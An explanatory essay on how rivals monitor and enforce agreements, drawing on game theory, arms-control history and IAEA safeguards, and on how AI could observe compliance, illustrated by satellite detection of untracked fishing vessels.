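# Monitoring and enforcing agreements between rivals, and what AI can do to observe compliance

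## What makes an agreement between rivals credible

States and companies that distrust one another still make agreements on weapons, pollution and, lately, artificial intelligence (AI). Such an agreement is credible when each party has good reason to expect the others to keep it, even though there is often no court to enforce it. Arms-control negotiators and game theorists have worked for decades on how to make such agreements credible, and computer scientists have more recently joined them.

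A US-Chinese understanding of November 2026 has few, if any, of the features that usually make an agreement between rivals credible. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both sides agree "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The written statements that followed the talks do not mention this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how it would work. In the Chinese account, which Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) took from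 Xinhua, Xi asked that AI always remain under human control, a broader and vaguer aim.

Even if both presidents meant it, each has a reason to worry about the other. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI in order to decide faster than its adversaries, and having a human approve each step takes time. Neither government can look into the other's command posts to check that the human is there. If it could look, it might still expect the other to drop the human when speed mattered most. Being unable to see what the other party does is the information problem. It needs a different remedy from the commitment problem, which is expecting the other party to break the deal once that is to its advantage, even when its actions are visible.

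### One dilemma, two problems

A simple game illustrates both problems. Two parties, A and B, have each promised not to do something. Each then chooses, without knowing the other's choice, whether to keep the promise. The numbers are what each party gains.

| | B keeps the promise | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the promise | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A breaks it | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

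Suppose two rivals, A and B, promise each other to cooperate. If B keeps the promise, A gets a payoff of 3 by keeping it too and 5 by breaking it. If B breaks it, A gets 0 by keeping it and 1 by breaking it. A does better by breaking it whatever B does, and B faces the same payoffs. Both therefore break it and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Talking beforehand and shaking hands make no difference, because on their own they don't change the payoffs.

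Repetition can change the outcome. Suppose A and B play many rounds, and each keeps the promise until the other breaks it, then never keeps it again. A party that breaks it in the first round gets 5, then 1 in every later round, for a total of 7 after three rounds. If both keep it, each gets 3 per round, or 9 after three. Breaking the promise leaves a party ahead after one round, level after two, and behind from the third on, so a party that cares enough about the later rounds will keep its word.

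That threat works only if A notices the breach. If B breaches in secret, B collects 5 each round, or 15 after three rounds, while A keeps complying and gets 0. In a price agreement, A might guess the truth from its own falling sales, but with a secret weapons programme the loss may not show until a war. False alarms also do damage. If A mistakes an innocent act by B for a breach, A stops complying, B responds in kind, and they end up with 1 each even though both had kept their word.

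A can't rely on B's word that it is complying, because B would say the same thing if it were cheating. The political scientist Fearon (1995) used the same problem to explain war in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. War destroys things that both sides value, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon asked what keeps rational leaders from finding it. Half of his answer is that leaders have private information about their own strength and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it to get a better deal.

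His example is the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Both estimates could not be right, and Fearon argues that the Russians refused to compromise largely because they thought Japan too weak to dare. Japan could not correct them. The Russians had no reason to believe an announcement about the quality of the Japanese army, and an explanation of how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. The same bind turns up in agreements of every sort: the evidence that would convince a rival is often evidence that one cannot afford to hand over. (Fearon's hidden facts are about strength and resolve, while in an agreement the hidden fact is more often conduct. The incentive to shade the truth carries over.)

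Even if A and B can observe each other perfectly, each still does better by breaking the agreement in a single round of the dilemma. Over many rounds, perfect monitoring helps a great deal, unless the first breach also ends the game. Fearon imagines two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but each prefers living in peace to a gunfight. Both want a bargain to live in peace, but without a sheriff they may not get it. Repeated play doesn't help, however long they expect to live side by side, because if one breaks the promise, the other is dead and can't retaliate. A breach that brings a decisive advantage before others can respond is called a breakout, and the possibility of one makes some agreements much harder than others.

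Fearon also put the point in algebra. Two states divide something worth 1 in total, and A's share is *x*. If A attacks first it wins everything with probability *p<sub>f</sub>*. If it waits and B attacks, A wins with the lower probability *p<sub>s</sub>*. Fighting costs them *c<sub>A</sub>* and *c<sub>B</sub>*. A will leave the peace alone only if *x* is greater than *p<sub>f</sub>* − *c<sub>A</sub>*, and B only if *x* is less than *p<sub>s</sub>* + *c<sub>B</sub>*. A share that satisfies both exists only when

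*p<sub>f</sub>* − *p<sub>s</sub>* < *c<sub>A</sub>* + *c<sub>B</sub>*,

or in words, when the advantage of going first is smaller than the combined cost of the fight. Take costs of 0.1 each. With winning chances of 0.55 for striking first and 0.45 for striking second, any share between 0.45 and 0.55 will hold. Raise the chances to 0.7 and 0.4, and A needs more than 0.6 while B will not tolerate A having more than 0.5. No share holds, although there are still shares that both would prefer to a war, and although neither side is hiding anything.

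Fearon doubted that this extreme case explains many real wars. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held strong views about the advantage of striking first, he did not find them reasoning that one side would attack no matter what settlement they reached. He thought it more plausible that the advantage of striking first shrinks the set of workable deals and so makes every other difficulty worse.

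*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) finds that large, rapid shifts in the distribution of power are a common mechanism behind several versions of the problem. Such shifts change the payoffs in the table over time. Suppose B expects A to become strong enough to take its 5 without fear of any reply. A can promise to be moderate then, but it can offer nothing beyond that promise, so B may prefer to act while it still can.

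Powell also gives the best reason for treating the two problems as separate. Rivals sometimes fight even after learning a lot about each other, but if hidden information were the only problem, learning more should bring them closer to agreement. For much of the 1930s, British leaders did not know how much Hitler wanted, and they made larger and larger concessions in the hope of satisfying him. After he occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia in 1939, they grew more confident that he wanted more than they were willing to give, and this growing certainty led to war. Powell also cites later work in which Fearon observes that both sides in a civil war usually have an accurate picture of each other after a few years of fighting, yet many such wars continue.

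Both articles are about war, and their historical cases illustrate the models more than they test them. Their logic still seems to apply to agreements on AI. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) gives several reasons why great powers will resist arms control for AI, and these fall into the same two categories. Cheating would be hard to detect and states are unwilling to disclose their capabilities, which is the information problem. The technology moves fast and nobody knows what military advantage it will bring, which closely resembles Powell's shifting power.

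### When talking is enough

Not every agreement between rivals is a prisoner's dilemma, which is worth checking before anyone builds an inspectorate. If the 5 in the table were a 2, a party that broke the promise alone would get less than the 3 it would get by keeping it, so each would comply as long as it expected the other to. The remaining danger is that both break the promise because each fears the other will. Fearon thought it farfetched that two states would both break a promise like this if coordination were their only problem, because communication should solve it.

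Confidence-building measures suit this kind of case. They are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other, such as the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. War on the Rocks classes the AI dialogue and incident channel that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 as confidence-building measures, since they include no means of verification or enforcement.

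It is unclear which game describes the November understanding, and the answer may differ between operations. Presumably neither president wants a machine to start a nuclear war by mistake, so the promise could be nearly self-enforcing there. In a fast cyber or drone battle, removing the human from the decision might bring a payoff of 5.

### What each remedy does to the numbers

Four terms recur in the study of agreements, and they act at different places in the dilemma.

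Monitoring means collecting information about what the parties do. It gives A a sign of which column B has chosen, so A's next move can depend on that sign. It doesn't change any of the numbers in the table.

Verification means using that information to judge whether a party is doing what the agreement requires. It needs a standard as well as facts, and the November understanding is especially weak on the standard. In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes that both governments adopt one definition of "meaningful human control", because otherwise they could use the same words to justify different degrees of machine autonomy. Sky News Arabia's analysis *تفاهم أميركي صيني.. هل يمنع الآلة من اتخاذ قرار القتل؟* describes how that could happen when a system picks the target and the moment, and an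 officer with no time and no independent information presses the button. A human is involved, but without an agreed definition, even a perfect recording would not show whether the state has complied.

Enforcement means responding to a breach so that the party responsible loses more than it gains. Suppose every breach brings a penalty of 3. If the other party keeps the promise, breaking it now yields 2 and keeping it yields 3. If the other party breaks it, breaking yields −2 and keeping yields 0. Keeping the promise is now the better choice whatever the other party does. (A penalty that reaches only some breaches would have to be larger.) But somebody has to impose the penalty. Sanctions hurt the country that imposes them as well as the target, so the threat to impose them is also a promise that the country may be better off breaking.

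A commitment device is an arrangement made in advance that prevents a party from breaking a promise or makes it lose something by doing so. If A and B each hand a deposit of 3 to a third party, who returns it only to those that complied, the payoffs are the same as with the penalty. But both have already handed over the money, so enforcement doesn't depend on the injured party's willingness to punish. A stronger device removes the option to break the agreement. If the gunslingers leave their guns at the edge of town, the row marked "breaks it" disappears. The option has to be removed for both at once. If only B disarms, A can get 3 by keeping the agreement or 5 by breaking it, so A has reason to break it and ruin B.

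### How states have watched each other

Inspectors and intelligence services had ways of monitoring rivals long before AI, and most proposals for AI build on them.

A declaration is a party's own statement of its sites, equipment or activities. It proves little by itself, but it gives monitors something specific to check, and even one undeclared site is evidence of a breach, regardless of what happens there. This depends on the parties continuing to make declarations. In 2023, War on the Rocks recounts, Russia announced that it would stop sharing the information about its armed forces that the Vienna Document, a European agreement, calls for.

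In an on-site inspection, people from the other party or an international body enter a place and compare what they find with the declaration. They can open doors, count objects and question staff. They also see things that have nothing to do with the agreement, so hosts limit where they can go and how long they can stay.

National technical means are a state's own satellites and sensors, which it operates from outside a rival's territory without needing permission. They work well for monitoring large objects such as missile silos and shipyards. They are close to useless for checking a promise about who approves an attack, because a command post where an officer decides looks the same from orbit as one where software does. An inspector with access to the consoles and approval logs would do better, but few armed forces would let a rival's inspector near either.

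### Four parts for an AI system

AI systems could take over some of this work from people, in four distinct parts.

- As an observer, an AI system would replace the analysts who search satellite images, shipping records or network traffic for signs of a breach.
- As a confidential auditor, it would replace the inspector who reads a party's secret records, and would release nothing but an agreed verdict.
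- As an adjudicator, it would replace the arbitrators or the commission that decide whether the evidence amounts to a breach.
- As an executor of commitments, it would replace the official or the bank that has to return the deposit, withhold it or impose the penalty.

The observer and the auditor address the information problem. The auditor is the more novel of the two because it might have given Japan in 1904 a way to prove one fact about its army without revealing its plan. Neither would have helped the gunslingers, who could already see each other clearly. The commitment problem calls for an executor that holds something a party would hate to lose, such as money or access to equipment. The executor acts on whatever verdict it receives, including a false alarm that a human official in its place might question before imposing the penalty.

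## How much detection an agreement needs

A monitor that misses most breaches can still sustain an agreement, because a party that keeps cheating runs the same risk of being caught in every round. The share of breaches the monitor must catch depends on the payoffs, how much the parties care about later rounds, and how often the monitor raises a false alarm.

The dilemma's payoffs are *T* = 5 (for temptation) from breaking the promise alone, *R* = 3 when both parties keep it, and *P* = 1 once the agreement has broken down. A payoff in the next round is worth *δ* times the same payoff now. This discount factor is below 1 because parties are impatient and can't be sure there will be a next round. At the end of each round, an alarm goes off with probability *d* if one party breached and *f* if both complied. For simplicity, we assume that any alarm, true or false, ends the agreement for good.

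Now measure everything against breakdown. A party that complies gets *R* − *P* more this round than it would after a breakdown. With probability 1 − *f* no alarm goes off, and it faces the same prospect one round later, which is worth *δ* as much. If *V* is the total, then *V* = (*R* − *P*) + *δ*(1 − *f*)*V*, which gives *V* = (*R* − *P*)/(1 − *δ* + *δf*). The same steps for a party that breaches in every round give (*T* − *P*)/(1 − *δ* + *δd*). So complying pays when

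(*R* − *P*)/(1 − *δ* + *δf*) ≥ (*T* − *P*)/(1 − *δ* + *δd*).

(A party that plans to cheat once and then behave faces the same condition.)

With *δ* at 0.9 and no false alarms, complying is worth 2/0.1, or 20, and breaching without monitoring is worth 4/0.1, or 40. Detection has to halve that value to remove the gain from breaching, and a *d* of about 11% is enough. At that rate, a monitor takes nine rounds on average to notice a persistent cheat. The required *d* rises quickly if the temptation to breach grows or the monitor makes mistakes.

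| Payoff from breaching alone (*T*) | False alarms per round (*f*) | Detection needed per round (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | about 11% |
| 5 | 5% | about 21% |
| 13 | 0 | about 56% |
| 13 | 5% | about 86% |

False alarms cost so much because they make honesty worth less. A party that expects the deal to collapse over somebody's mistake has less to lose by cheating. Write *g* for (*T* − *P*)/(*R* − *P*), the gain from breaching as a multiple of the gain from cooperating, and the condition becomes

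*d* ≥ (*g* − 1)(1 − *δ*)/*δ* + *gf*.

Each percentage point of false alarms raises the required detection rate by *g* points, which is 2 points when *T* is 5 and 6 points when *T* is 13. When *T* is 13, even a monitor that catches every breach isn't good enough once false alarms pass about 7% per round. Impatience also raises the required detection rate. If *δ* drops from 0.9 to 0.5, the rate in the first row rises from 11% to 100%.

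Ending the agreement permanently after any alarm is the harshest rule. A milder rule would do less damage after a false alarm, but it would also weaken the threat against cheating.

### When one breach is enough

Even if detection is certain, a cheater gets *T* for one round, because detection comes afterwards. In the example, complying is worth 20 more than breakdown, so no monitor can deter cheating if a single round of it yields more than 21. A breakout is worse still, because the formula assumes that the other side can respond and bring the cheater's payoff back down to 1, which may be impossible once the breach is complete. Someone has to notice the breach before then, and *d* doesn't measure how early detection comes.

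*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models secret arming as a race between finishing a weapon and being noticed. In each period of secret work, a state has a chance *λ* of completing the weapon. If it fails, its rival has a chance *d* of noticing the attempt. If the rival can stop the work once it notices, the chance that the weapon comes first is *λ*/(*λ* + *d*(1 − *λ*)). A slow programme (*λ* = 10%) under poor monitoring (*d* = 10%) succeeds 53% of the time, as does a fast programme (*λ* = 50%) under good monitoring (*d* = 90%).

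Coe and Vaynman nevertheless argue that speed alone need not rule out a deal. Without a deal, the state could arm just as fast and its rival would respond just as slowly. A deal with perfect monitoring leaves neither side worse off militarily than having no deal, and it saves both the cost of arming. In terms of the table, a state capable of a breakout would expect more than 1 without an agreement, so 1 is the wrong number to compare with. Their online appendix extends the main results to rivals that can both arm. But the argument holds only if the rival is as ready to respond under the deal as it would be without one, which seems doubtful if the deal has led it to close factories and disband the teams that ran them.

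### Inspecting some of the sites

Inspectors rarely have the staff to look everywhere. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes a mathematical model of this problem, in which an inspector checks whether someone is keeping a legal obligation that they may have an interest in violating. Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation worked out an early version in 1962, in which the inspector must spread a few inspections over a larger number of periods. The field has since spread to auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance, according to *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002). These models extend ordinary statistical testing to cases where an opponent chooses when and where to commit the violation.

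In the simplest case a state decides whether to cheat at one of its sites. Inspectors visit a certain share of sites at random, and a visit to the right site exposes the breach with a certain probability. Multiply the two and the result is the chance of catching the state. Cheating doesn't pay when

inspection rate × detection rate ≥ gain/(gain + penalty).

With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 30, the state must face a 25% chance of exposure. If a visit exposes 80% of breaches, inspectors have to visit about 31% of the sites. Raising the penalty to 90 would reduce that to 12.5%. If the penalty stayed at 30 and a visit exposed only 20% of breaches, even visiting every site would not reach the required 25%.

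The visits have to be unpredictable, or the state will cheat wherever the inspectors aren't going. When the visits deter cheating, inspectors find nothing, and their funders may question the expense. If the visits then become less frequent, the state has a reason to cheat again. An inspectorate therefore does better to commit to a rate of visits in advance than to decide each year whether they seem worthwhile.

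### Most alarms can be false

When cheating is rare, even a monitor with a low error rate can raise mostly false alarms, because there are so many more honest sites than cheats. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 sites are cheating, and a monitor flags 95% of the cheats and 5% of the honest sites. It raises about 59 alarms, but only 9 or 10 of them, about 16%, point to a real breach.

Catching the remaining cheats barely helps, since even perfect detection raises the share of alarms that are correct to only 17%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% raises that share to about half.

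An agreement of this size also couldn't last if any alarm ended it. The *f* in the repeated game is the chance of a false alarm anywhere in the agreement. If each of 990 honest sites has a 5% chance of setting one off, at least one false alarm is practically certain in every round. To keep *f* at 5% overall, the monitor could wrongly flag an honest site only about once in 19,000 checks. So an alarm has to lead to a second check before any other response. A second check with the same error rates would leave about 9 correct alarms and 2 or 3 false ones, provided that its mistakes are independent of those in the first. They wouldn't be independent if, for example, two analysts misread the same blurry photograph.

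### How the IAEA sets its goals

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, has to turn this sort of reasoning into work plans. In 2024 it applied its verification measures, called safeguards, across 190 states, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The current figures are in the IAEA (2022) safeguards glossary, which replaced the 2001 edition.

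The IAEA's basic unit is the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material with which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive can't be ruled out, allowing for losses in manufacture. The IAEA also estimates the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
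| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in irradiated fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The conversion times assume that the state already has the necessary plants and has tested the process. They exclude the time needed to transport the material and assemble the weapon. Under the IAEA's standard criteria, the conversion times determine how quickly the agency must be able to detect a diversion, which is how it addresses the breakout problem. Inspectors therefore need to check metal far more often than reactor fuel.

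How many items inspectors check depends on the significant quantity. If a store holds 1,000 containers with 0.8 kg of plutonium in each, a state that wants 8 kg has to empty ten of them, and an inspector who measures about 205 at random has a 90% chance of picking at least one of those. If each container held 8 kg, the state would need to empty only one, and the inspector would have to measure 900 for the same chance. The state could also take 8 grams from each of the 1,000 0.8 kg containers, which a quick measurement might miss. The IAEA can split a sample among two or three methods and use the most precise one on only a few items.

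Inspectors commonly aim for a detection probability of 20%, 50% or 90%. As in the inspection game, the IAEA treats detection as two steps, picking a bad item and then recognising it as bad. It usually sets a low false-alarm probability in its material accounts, such as 1%.

It does not derive the three levels from gains and penalties, and it calls deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable". The inspection game does show how large a penalty each level would require. A 20% chance of exposure deters a state only if the penalty is at least four times the gain. At 50% the penalty must at least equal the gain, and at 90% one ninth of the gain is enough. Nobody knows what a bomb is worth to a particular government, so it is hard to say which level is adequate.

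States also try to lower the detection rate. The glossary lists methods such as false records, dummy fuel assemblies and material borrowed from another plant during an inspection. To catch borrowing, inspectors can visit two or more plants at the same time.

This sampling covers places that inspectors know about. The IAEA overhauled its system in the 1990s after the discovery of undeclared material and activities in some states. It now looks at a state's nuclear activities as a whole, and compares the state's reports with what inspectors collect and with outside sources (Krawec 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). Even so, it was an Iranian opposition group that publicly exposed Iran's secret programme in 2002 (Wasil, Reed and colleagues 2024, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*). Inspectors then found that Iran had violated its obligations.

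### Monitoring that reassures also exposes

Rivals rarely agree to enough monitoring, even though more of it should make agreements safer. World military spending came to about 2.2% of economic output in 2016, and most of it was not subject to any agreed limit. Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse monitoring because inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance also see things that would help an enemy. They consider the usual explanation, that states fear secret cheating, incomplete because a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors in.

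In their model, one state may arm and the other monitors it. With *d* for detection again, the state keeps the deal when

*δ*[*λ* + *d*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *c*.

*S* is the surplus that the deal creates by sparing both sides the cost of arming or fighting. The left side is the part of *S* that the state can expect to lose through detection of either the weapon or the attempt to build it. On the right, *G* is the advantage of having the weapon and *c* is the cost of trying to build it. This condition sets a lower limit on *d*, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. There is also an upper limit, which they call the security requirement, because the monitoring side must not learn so much that it would rather attack or arm itself than keep the deal.

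Suppose that spying alone gives a detection probability of 30% and an agreement needs at least 60%. If the host can safely allow enough access to raise the probability to 70%, any level from 60% to 70% will support a deal. If it can safely allow only enough to reach 50%, there is no deal, although both sides would be better off with one.

The gap between floor and ceiling depends on the weapon and on the country. Inspections need to be more intrusive for small items that a state can make quickly in many places, or for items that resemble civilian goods. An inspection gives away little at a civilian firm in a country with a free press, but might give away a great deal at an army base in a closed state. A ban on producing bomb material is therefore easier to monitor than a ban on turning it into bombs, which a state could do in a small workshop on almost any base.

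Coe and Vaynman tested the argument on three periods of history, and the most striking involves Iraq. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Yet it kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and sites of the Special Security Office. That office was responsible for hiding the weapons programmes and for guarding Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the 2003 invasion followed.

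Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but could not agree on limits for armies or aircraft. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, so spies and newspapers were enough to monitor compliance. Limits on land and air forces would have required inspectors, which Britain opposed. Inspectors could have revealed that its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

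US-Soviet talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but the similar SALT I talks later succeeded, which Coe and Vaynman credit to improvements in satellites between the two. Satellites could not keep track of the small mobile missiles covered by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, so both sides needed inspectors. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept them at home. It later proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the details of permitted missiles.

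### How well the argument holds up

The warships and SALT I are the best evidence for the argument, because monitoring without the host's cooperation explains both the deals that states made and similar ones that they didn't. The INF case is weaker because Coe and Vaynman measure how severe the trade-off was by what officials thought of it, and Soviet leaders changed their minds after concluding that their military was mainly hiding waste and incompetence. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in 1985, the year the successful round began, so the new leadership may explain the treaty just as well as the new inspection scheme does. Vaynman's 2026 book seems to allow for this, since it says that uncertainty from leadership changes or unrest can enable arms control, according to the summary in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*.

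Coe and Vaynman also note that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of military spending over two centuries, and infer that the trade-off explains a substantial share of failures. But finding the trade-off in an arms race doesn't show that the race would have stopped without it. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, points out that states also negotiate to gain an advantage over their rivals. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a state that wants superiority should want it at the lowest cost. That is sound, but the two sides still have to agree on who will be superior. According to Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, verification becomes the issue only once both sides are open to a deal.

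Some agreements have also ended for reasons that have little to do with detection. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted extensive monitoring of its civilian plants, and the IAEA at first confirmed that it was complying. The United States withdrew in 2018 anyway, partly because it thought the limits too narrow. Russia stopped American inspections under New START in 2022 and suspended its participation the next year, citing Western support for Ukraine. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is reluctant to act on breaches even when it knows of them. If it is right, the penalty in the inspection game is close to zero, and no amount of inspection will deter cheating.

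States signed the Biological Weapons Convention without any inspections, and the Soviet Union broke it in secret until defectors revealed the programme. The United States later rejected a proposed verification method because it might expose proprietary information. The convention is not a counterexample to Coe and Vaynman's theory, because they count something as a deal only if neither side arms or fights, and a major party ignored this treaty. Their theory is therefore better at predicting when states will comply than when they will sign.

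The model also leaves out false alarms. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate would not change their results, but a higher one would make deals harder to sustain. When the temptation is large, as in the example with *T* at 13, only a very low rate counts as modest.

### Which terms AI could change

The inspection rate is probably the easiest to improve, because it depends so much on staff time. IAEA software already collects news reports, scientific papers and social media posts, and an AI system ranks them by likely relevance. Analysts then confirm or discard the items, as Krawec describes. If AI can do the same for camera footage and plant records, the same staff could inspect more than 31% of sites.

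False alarms may matter more than missed violations. An AI system that competently rechecked every alarm would improve the 16% figure more than one that caught the last few violations. But its errors would have to be independent of the first system's, which is hard to guarantee if developers trained both on similar data. Developers also usually measure detection rates on past cases, and a state that knows how the system works will try to cheat in a way that resembles none of them.

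The speed of detection also matters. A system that reads sensor data every day gives a rival more time to respond than an inspector who comes once a month. For plutonium metal, that extra time could determine whether the rival responds in time.

The trade-off between transparency and security eases if AI improves what a state can see from outside, as satellites did before SALT I. Outside observation helps less with agreements about AI itself. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, considers it of limited use for computing because it can't reliably show what a data centre is running. The paper calls the trade-off the central political challenge for some AI agreements. It judges that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort. Even then, it expects only limited verification for AI-enabled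 weapons.

Coe and Vaynman suggest another solution, a third party that sees everything and reveals only whether the state is complying. States have feared that such a monitor would be biased or that the rival's spies would infiltrate it. A confidential AI auditor is an attempt to build a monitor that both sides can trust.

AI could also make matters worse. It raises *λ* if it speeds up weapons development, and *G* if it makes the resulting weapon more decisive. It can also lower the limit on access, because software that searches inspection photographs for hidden missiles can also search them for gaps in the surrounding air defences.

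## Watching compliance from a distance with AI

AI systems have been used longest for observation. Software already searches radar images for fishing boats, seismic recordings for explosions, and camera footage for nuclear fuel being moved. The steps are much the same each time: collecting data, detecting objects or events, matching them against declarations, ranking the mismatches, and passing the top ones to a human analyst. Machine learning, in which software derives its rules from examples instead of a programmer writing them, can help with most of these steps.

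| Step | What machine learning does | Where errors enter |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Little, though it can help choose where to point a sensor | No sensor covers the place and hour of the breach |
| Detect | Separates objects or events from the background | Small or crowded objects go unnoticed, and rocks or noise pass for objects |
| Match | Scores how well each detection fits each declaration | An honest party's record is late or missing, or fits the wrong object |
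| Rank | Puts the oddest mismatches first | A real breach resembles routine activity and lands low on the list |
| Review | Gathers related records for the analyst | The analyst trusts the ranking too much, or runs out of time |

These errors compound, so the accuracy of one step is a poor guide to the accuracy of the whole chain. Suppose that sensors cover half of all breaches, the detector picks up 90% of those, the matching step flags 90% of the detected breaches, and analysts have time to review 80% of the flagged ones. The chain then catches 32% of breaches. A perfect detector would raise that to only 36%, while sensors that covered every breach would double it to 65%.

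### Fishing boats that send no signal

Large ships carry the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a transmitter that continually broadcasts their identity and position to prevent collisions. These declarations can be checked against satellite radar, which detects ships whether or not they broadcast. In *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar*, Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues (2022) developed a way to match radar detections to AIS signals on the open ocean. They estimated that vessels without a signal accounted for about 35% of longline fishing north of Madagascar, but only 10% near French Polynesia and Kiribati's Line Islands.

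Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024), in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, applied the approach to coastal waters around the world from 2017 to 2021. They used images from Sentinel-1, a pair of European radar satellites that work at night and through cloud. Their detector starts with a statistical rule that involves no learning. A pixel may be a ship if

*x* > *μ* + *nσ*,

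where *x* is the strength of its radar echo, *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the echoes from the sea around it, and *n* is a threshold. Comparing each pixel with its own surroundings keeps a patch of rough water from setting off hundreds of alarms. The images changed over the years, so the team had to raise *n* from 14 in 2016 to 22 or 24 by 2020, depending on the satellite, to keep finding about 60% of vessels between 15 and 20 metres long.

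A neural network then used a small image tile around each candidate to estimate the object's length and the probability that it was real. It was trained on about 12,000 tiles labelled by specialists and correctly classified 97.5% of the tiles held back for testing. Its length estimates were typically off by 22 metres, or roughly one pixel, which is tolerable for a tanker but too large to reliably tell a 20-metre boat from a 35-metre one.

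Matching is harder than it sounds, because a ship rarely broadcasts at the moment the satellite passes. A ship travelling at 10 knots covers about 3 km in ten minutes, and several others may be within that distance. Paolo and colleagues used a year of AIS data to map where ships of a given class and speed tend to be some minutes before or after a broadcast. They then scored every possible pairing of a signal with a radar detection:

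score = *p* × *L*<sub>detect</sub> × *L*<sub>match</sub>.

Here *p* is how likely it is that the ship was at that spot, *L*<sub>detect</sub> is how likely the radar was to pick it up, and *L*<sub>match</sub> reflects how well its registered length fits the length in the image. The software accepts the highest-scoring pairing, removes both halves and repeats. Someone has to set the lowest score the software will accept. If this cut-off is too strict, ships that kept transmitting look as if they had switched off their transmitters, and if it is too loose, a ship that did switch off is given a neighbour's identity.

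The last model separated fishing vessels from the rest. Images with a resolution of about 20 metres show little detail, so it relied largely on each vessel's estimated length and 11 maps of the surrounding waters, covering such things as depth, distance from port and temperature. It was right on 90.5% of test cases. But its training labels came from ships that broadcast their identity, and Paolo and colleagues then applied it to ships that don't. They also checked how much the results depended on their assumptions about the mix of vessels. When they calibrated the model for two-thirds fishing vessels, it classified 77% of the untracked ships as fishing vessels. When they calibrated it for one-third, the share was 63%.

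With that allowance, they found that 72–76% of industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking data, compared with 21–30% of transport and energy vessels. The detector picked up more than 95% of ships over 50 metres and around 80% of those between 25 and 50 metres. Its detection rate fell steeply for ships under 25 metres and was also lower for ships within a kilometre of one another. False detections made up at most about 2% of the total, but that estimate comes from quiet waters more than 20 km from shore. The error rate could well be higher among the rocks and small islands of a busy coast.

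An untracked ship has not necessarily broken any rule. The duty to carry AIS varies by country, vessel size and activity. Satellites also receive AIS signals poorly in some waters, and some governments restrict what shore stations pick up. In Asia, most of the untracked transport and energy vessels were in areas with poor reception, so many of them may have been broadcasting. *DarkVesselNet* (2026), a proposal for combining radar, optical images and ship tracks, recommends against calling a radar detection that matches no ship track a dark vessel without documenting the matching rules. It also recommends scoring detection and matching separately, which would distinguish errors that a single accuracy figure combines.

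Patterns across many detections can reveal more than any single detection. The densest fishing that Paolo and colleagues found anywhere from 2017 to 2019 was off the west coast of North Korea, at about 40 vessels per 1,000 square kilometres. Fishing there peaked every May, when China bans fishing in its own waters, and fell by 85% when North Korea closed its borders during the pandemic. These patterns don't identify individual boats, but they give a good idea of where to send a patrol.

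Two 2025 studies in *Science* used satellites to detect fishing in marine protected areas, and their results appear to conflict. In *Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing*, Seguin, Le Manach and colleagues (2025) found industrial fishing in 47% of coastal protected areas between 2022 and 2024, with 67% of the vessel detections untracked. In *Little-to-no industrial fishing occurs in fully and highly protected marine areas*, Raynor, Orofino and colleagues (2025) found an average of one fishing vessel per 20,000 square kilometres when the satellite passed, one-ninth of the density in unprotected waters.

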